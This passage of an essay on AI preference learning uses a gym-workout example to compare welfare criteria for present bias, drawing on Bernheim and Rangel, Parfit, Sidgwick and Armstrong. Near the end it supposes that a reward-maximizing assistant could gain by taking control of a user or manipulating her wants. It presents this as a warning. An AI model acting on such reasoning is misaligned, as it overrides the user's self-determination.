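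One argument for the criterion resembles a majority vote. On every day before the workout, she compares effort and benefit using δ alone. β affects the comparison only on the day itself, so she favors exercising on nearly all the days she considers it.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, object that the votes can be counted in more than one way. Counting days favors the long run, but counting how often people face each kind of decision might favor the short run. The majority could also be wrong, because people may understand their needs best when those needs are immediate and concrete, and think about them too abstractly from a distance. In that case, the woman's mistake was to plan the workout. The quasi-hyperbolic formula fits this explanation and the usual one about temptation equally well.

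The long-run criterion also classes inconsistency, rather than impatience, as the mistake. The steadily impatient woman has β = 1 and δ = 0.5, so she is right to leave by this criterion, even though she does the same calculation at the gym door as the present-biased woman. Someone who thinks neglecting next year's health is a mistake would want both women to stay.

*Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) introduced the term "present-focused preferences" for a large class of models in which people give priority to the present, including present bias as a special case. The term is more neutral because it describes how people choose without implying that they choose badly.

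### Respecting choices unless she misunderstood them

Bernheim and Rangel propose that an option x is unambiguously better for someone than y if she never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, their rule doesn't rank the two. An observer can apply the rule without knowing what she really wants.

The day before, the present-biased woman prefers to exercise, but at the door she prefers to go home, so the rule does not rank the two options. It would rank them if the payoffs changed enough for her preferences to agree. With an immediate bonus of 2 for exercising, she would want to exercise at both times. If the workout were instead 15 units more unpleasant, she would want to go home at both times. With a bonus below 1, or extra unpleasantness below 14, her preferences would still conflict and the rule would not rank the options.

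This range grows quickly with delay. Suppose that β = 0.95, δ = 1 and each step is a day. By Bernheim and Rangel's formula, a reward in a month is unambiguously better than one today only if it is about 4.7 times as large. A reward in a year must be about 135 million times as large. The figures grow this fast because their rule covers every way of presenting a choice, including a long series of temptations. On each day, she might accept a reward 5 percent smaller to have it a day sooner, and these losses multiply. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the rule may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

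They therefore consider counting only choices that settle the whole plan at once and ignoring those made in stages. For ordinary budgets, the best plan is then the one she would choose at the beginning. If the first period is short, this is close to the long-run criterion. But the beginning has this special status because nobody can choose her own past, so her later choices can't show how much she cares about what has already happened. That gap in the evidence seems a weak reason to overrule her choice at the gym.

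Bernheim and Rangel would also discard a choice if independent evidence showed that the person had misunderstood her options. For example, many American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Similarly, if someone chooses differently when part of the information is in writing, it matters whether the room was too dark for her to read it properly.

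Bernheim and Rangel count wrong forecasts as misunderstandings, so their rule could help the misinformed woman. If a researcher showed that she expects half the benefit she will get, the assistant could disregard her choice. The atemporal mirrors are also evidence of misunderstanding, because they show that people make errors when they combine amounts and delays.

But under this rule, only errors about what the options are count as mistakes. Suppose a woman knows exactly how good she will feel next year, believes this should count in full, and still gives it half its weight when she decides. By Bernheim and Rangel's definition, she has not made a mistake. The definition protects people from interference, but only by excluding one of the explanations in dispute.

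Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, suggests that regulators should presume in favor of people's choices about their own lives if those choices are well informed and sufficiently free from behavioral biases. To apply this to the gym example, a regulator would already need to know whether impatience is a bias.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticizes a broader habit in behavioral economics of imagining that each person contains a rational agent whose preferences are distorted by psychological flaws. If no such agent exists, removing the flaws won't uncover its preferences. Bernheim and Rangel's rule is less vulnerable to this criticism because it doesn't assume that true preferences exist.

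### Letting her decide

Asking the woman herself which of her choices should count can't settle the dispute. Bernheim and Rangel reply that she would have to answer before the workout, when the effort is still at a distance. Her answer would then be a choice made at a distance, and the dispute is about whether such choices are better. A further choice about which choice to trust would have the same problem, as would every choice after it.

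Asking her afterwards doesn't help much either, because by then the effort is over and only the benefit remains. The gym door is the only place where she has to weigh the effort while facing it.

In a comment on an essay by Armstrong, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same beliefs and preferences produce both, any difference between them must come from bias. If the present-biased woman acts as if the next step has a weight of 0.5 but approves of plans as if it has a weight of 0.9, at least one of these weights isn't her real one. Martin expected approval to be less biased than action, "or at least differently" biased. Approval could easily be more biased in some cases, because people like to approve of admirable plans. Martin agreed that someone would still have to label some examples of bias, but hoped that fewer would be enough.

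Armstrong also hopes that a few labels could be enough, but describes a pessimistic scenario in which some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. A program that learned from the labels would then make serious errors as soon as it went beyond its examples. Impatience looks like a hard case because the experts who would label the examples disagree about it.

Her reasons may be more useful to an assistant than her verdict. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences don't capture the rich meaning of human values, and that some values may not be comparable on a single scale. The woman might say that she promised her daughter to look after herself, or that she has had an awful week and needs to rest. An assistant could then ask whether she still feels bound by the promise, or whether a short workout would leave enough time to rest. It could not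 get these questions from a weight of 0.5 alone. But if she cares about both keeping the promise and resting, the assistant still has to decide which matters more.

### Is it irrational to care less about later?

Some philosophers think that impatience is a mistake even when it is consistent and well informed. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a mere difference in time is no reason to care more about one moment of one's life than another. He accepted discounting the future because it is uncertain. John Rawls agreed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that rationality requires equal concern for all parts of one's life.

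In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Monday. He is consistent and knows all the facts, including that the agony will hurt just as much when Tuesday comes, but his preference still seems irrational. If it is arbitrary to ignore pain because it will come on a Tuesday, it may also be arbitrary to care less about pain because it will come next year.

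On this view, even the steadily impatient woman should exercise. But Hume held that reason can only correct beliefs and find ways to satisfy desires. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer a lesser good to one we acknowledge to be greater. A follower of Hume could therefore say that the steadily impatient woman makes no mistake. Yet Hume deplored people's preference for the near over the remote and thought it led to fatal errors in their conduct. So one can regret impatience without thinking it violates reason.

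Parfit also gave arguments against equal concern for all times. Suppose you wake up in a hospital and don't remember whether you had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it today. Most people would hope the surgery was yesterday. If that is reasonable, timing can matter in itself, at least between the past and the future. Parfit also thought that someone might reasonably care less about a distant future self who will share few of her memories and plans. This may justify discounting the distant future, but it does little to justify neglecting one's health next year.

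Even if Sidgwick was right, the steadily impatient woman might not secretly value next year as much as this year. Her values might be irrational. An assistant that corrected them would serve what she ought to want instead of what she does want, and people would disagree about whether that is help or interference.

The table shows what an assistant should encourage each woman to do under four of these assumptions, if the assistant knows the true benefit is 30 and has independent evidence of the misinformed woman's error.

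| | Present-biased | Steadily impatient | Misinformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the long-run criterion | Stay | Leave | Stay |
| Respect choices unless she misunderstood | No verdict | Leave | Stay |
| Follow what she says the day before | Stay | Leave | Leave |
| Count all times equally | Stay | Stay | Stay |

### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show how evidence from inside an agent might help. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. This gives her a full house, which probably beats Bob's hand unless he holds the other two tens. But Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means the better hand wins the money.

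She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites.

Suppose we can read the program Alice follows. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. The code seems to show whether she wants money or love.

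It does so only if its labels are accurate. A variable called "chance of winning" might measure something else, and a brain has no labels. Armstrong and Mindermann identify this as the old problem of symbol grounding, which is the problem of how a symbol inside a system gets its meaning.

Alice's two programs would also behave differently in other hands of cards, such as one in which she knows Bob's cards. The steadily impatient woman and the misinformed woman may be harder to tell apart by their behavior, but their brains might differ. Suppose researchers found a signal that tracked how good each woman expected a later reward to be. It would be 30 in the steadily impatient woman, before a later step halved it, and 15 from the start in the misinformed woman. The researchers could test their interpretation by checking whether the signal rises and falls with the woman's own forecasts across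 many rewards.

Bernheim and Rangel make an argument of this kind about addiction. They cite evidence that a brain system learns which cues predict rewards, and that repeated use of an addictive drug makes this system malfunction when the user encounters drug-related cues. They conclude that welfare judgments should rely on choices the user makes in other circumstances, such as commitments made in advance. This is a reason to give less weight to choices an addict makes around drug cues, but not to an ordinary decision to skip the gym.

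Brain data could therefore show that someone's forecasts are wrong. It is harder to see how such data could show that accurate forecasts receive the wrong weight. Even if researchers found the exact circuit that halves the 30 and agreed about every neuron in it, one could call it the mechanism by which she cares less about the future, and another could call it a fault.

### Preferences as a stance

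Armstrong thinks this kind of disagreement isn't about a hidden fact. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program is to assume it wants to win. The stance is good if the predictions come true.

Armstrong's "preference stance" is meant instead to find out what someone wants in order to satisfy it. Accurate predictions can't show that we have taken the right preference stance, because people with opposite preferences can behave identically. Armstrong says that a superintelligent AI could predict humans perfectly, conclude that they are fully rational, and not be wrong.

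If he is right, the question in the gym example is which interpretation to adopt, and why. One interpretation could still be worse than another if it ignored the woman's own view of her life or depended on false beliefs about exercise. But an assistant couldn't defend its interpretation just by saying that it had discovered her real preferences.

*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* summarizes Armstrong's proposal for constructing an interpretation from people's own judgments. The procedure starts from "partial preferences", which are simple judgments that A is better than B, together with the mental model the person was using when she made them. It then sorts these by level, with judgments about the world at the bottom and judgments about other judgments higher up, and combines them from the top down into a single utility function.

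Suppose the woman gives a weight of 3 to being fit next year and a weight of 4 to resting tonight. She also wishes tiredness influenced her less, which halves the weight on resting to 2. Exercise then wins by 3 to 2. But if we asked her another question, we might learn that she also wishes she could stop treating herself as a self-improvement project. If this halves the weight on fitness to 1.5, resting wins by 2 to 1.5.

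Armstrong hopes that the choice of how to combine the judgments won't matter much for avoiding disasters. This is plausible for outcomes that are bad according to nearly all of a person's judgments, such as a life without human contact, but less so for closely balanced questions like whether to skip a workout. The procedure also rests on the normative assumption that the comparisons people make in their heads should count as their preferences.

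### What an assistant could do while unsure

An assistant advising the present-biased woman at the gym door should persuade her to stay if it accepts the long-run criterion, by which she would gain 14. It should help her get home if it instead trusts an informed person's judgment at the moment of action, by which staying would leave her 1 worse off.

The assistant might weigh the two possibilities by their probabilities, as in the earlier comparison with the impatient buyer. Persuading her to stay would then seem worthwhile whenever the long-run criterion has more than about a 7 percent chance of being right, so the assistant would pester her constantly. This calculation leaves out how much she minds being pushed, and it again depends on units of reward that may not be comparable.

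Armstrong and Mindermann warn that if a person plans imperfectly, a machine that maximizes her rewards can always gain by taking control. They admit that their model doesn't represent self-determination, which many people would think she had lost.

A machine could also gain by changing what she wants. Suppose it assigns a 1 percent probability to her real wants being whatever she wants after it has manipulated her. If it could give her new wants that were worth 2,000 to satisfy, this possibility would add 20 to its expected total, more than the 14 at stake in the workout. A small doubt about her values could therefore lead the machine to manipulate her, which is far worse than nagging.

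Less intrusive actions can make sense under several of the assumptions. The assistant could show her what she wrote the morning after her last workout. This would correct the misinformed woman's forecast, and she would then want to exercise. The present-biased woman might still go home, but she would have accurate information. The assistant could also ask her the day before, and again at the door, whether she wants to exercise. If her answers differed, it could ask what had changed, since she might be ill or have had bad news.

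It could also offer a small commitment that is easy to escape. Suppose the woman pays a deposit of 2 the day before and gets it back as soon as she exercises. At the door, exercising is now worth −16 + 2 + 15 = 1 to the present-biased woman, so she exercises. If she is ill and the workout would be 20 units more unpleasant, she goes home and loses only 2. She can cancel future deposits with a day's notice. An ordinary workout leaves her 14 better off if the long-run criterion is right, and 1 worse off if her judgment at the door is right.

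The deposit should stay small, because people can misjudge which commitments they will keep, as many of the bank clients with savings contracts did. The steadily impatient woman would refuse it, since she doesn't want to exercise at either time. If she already knew how much better she would feel next year, the assistant would need something like Sidgwick's principle to justify pressing her further.
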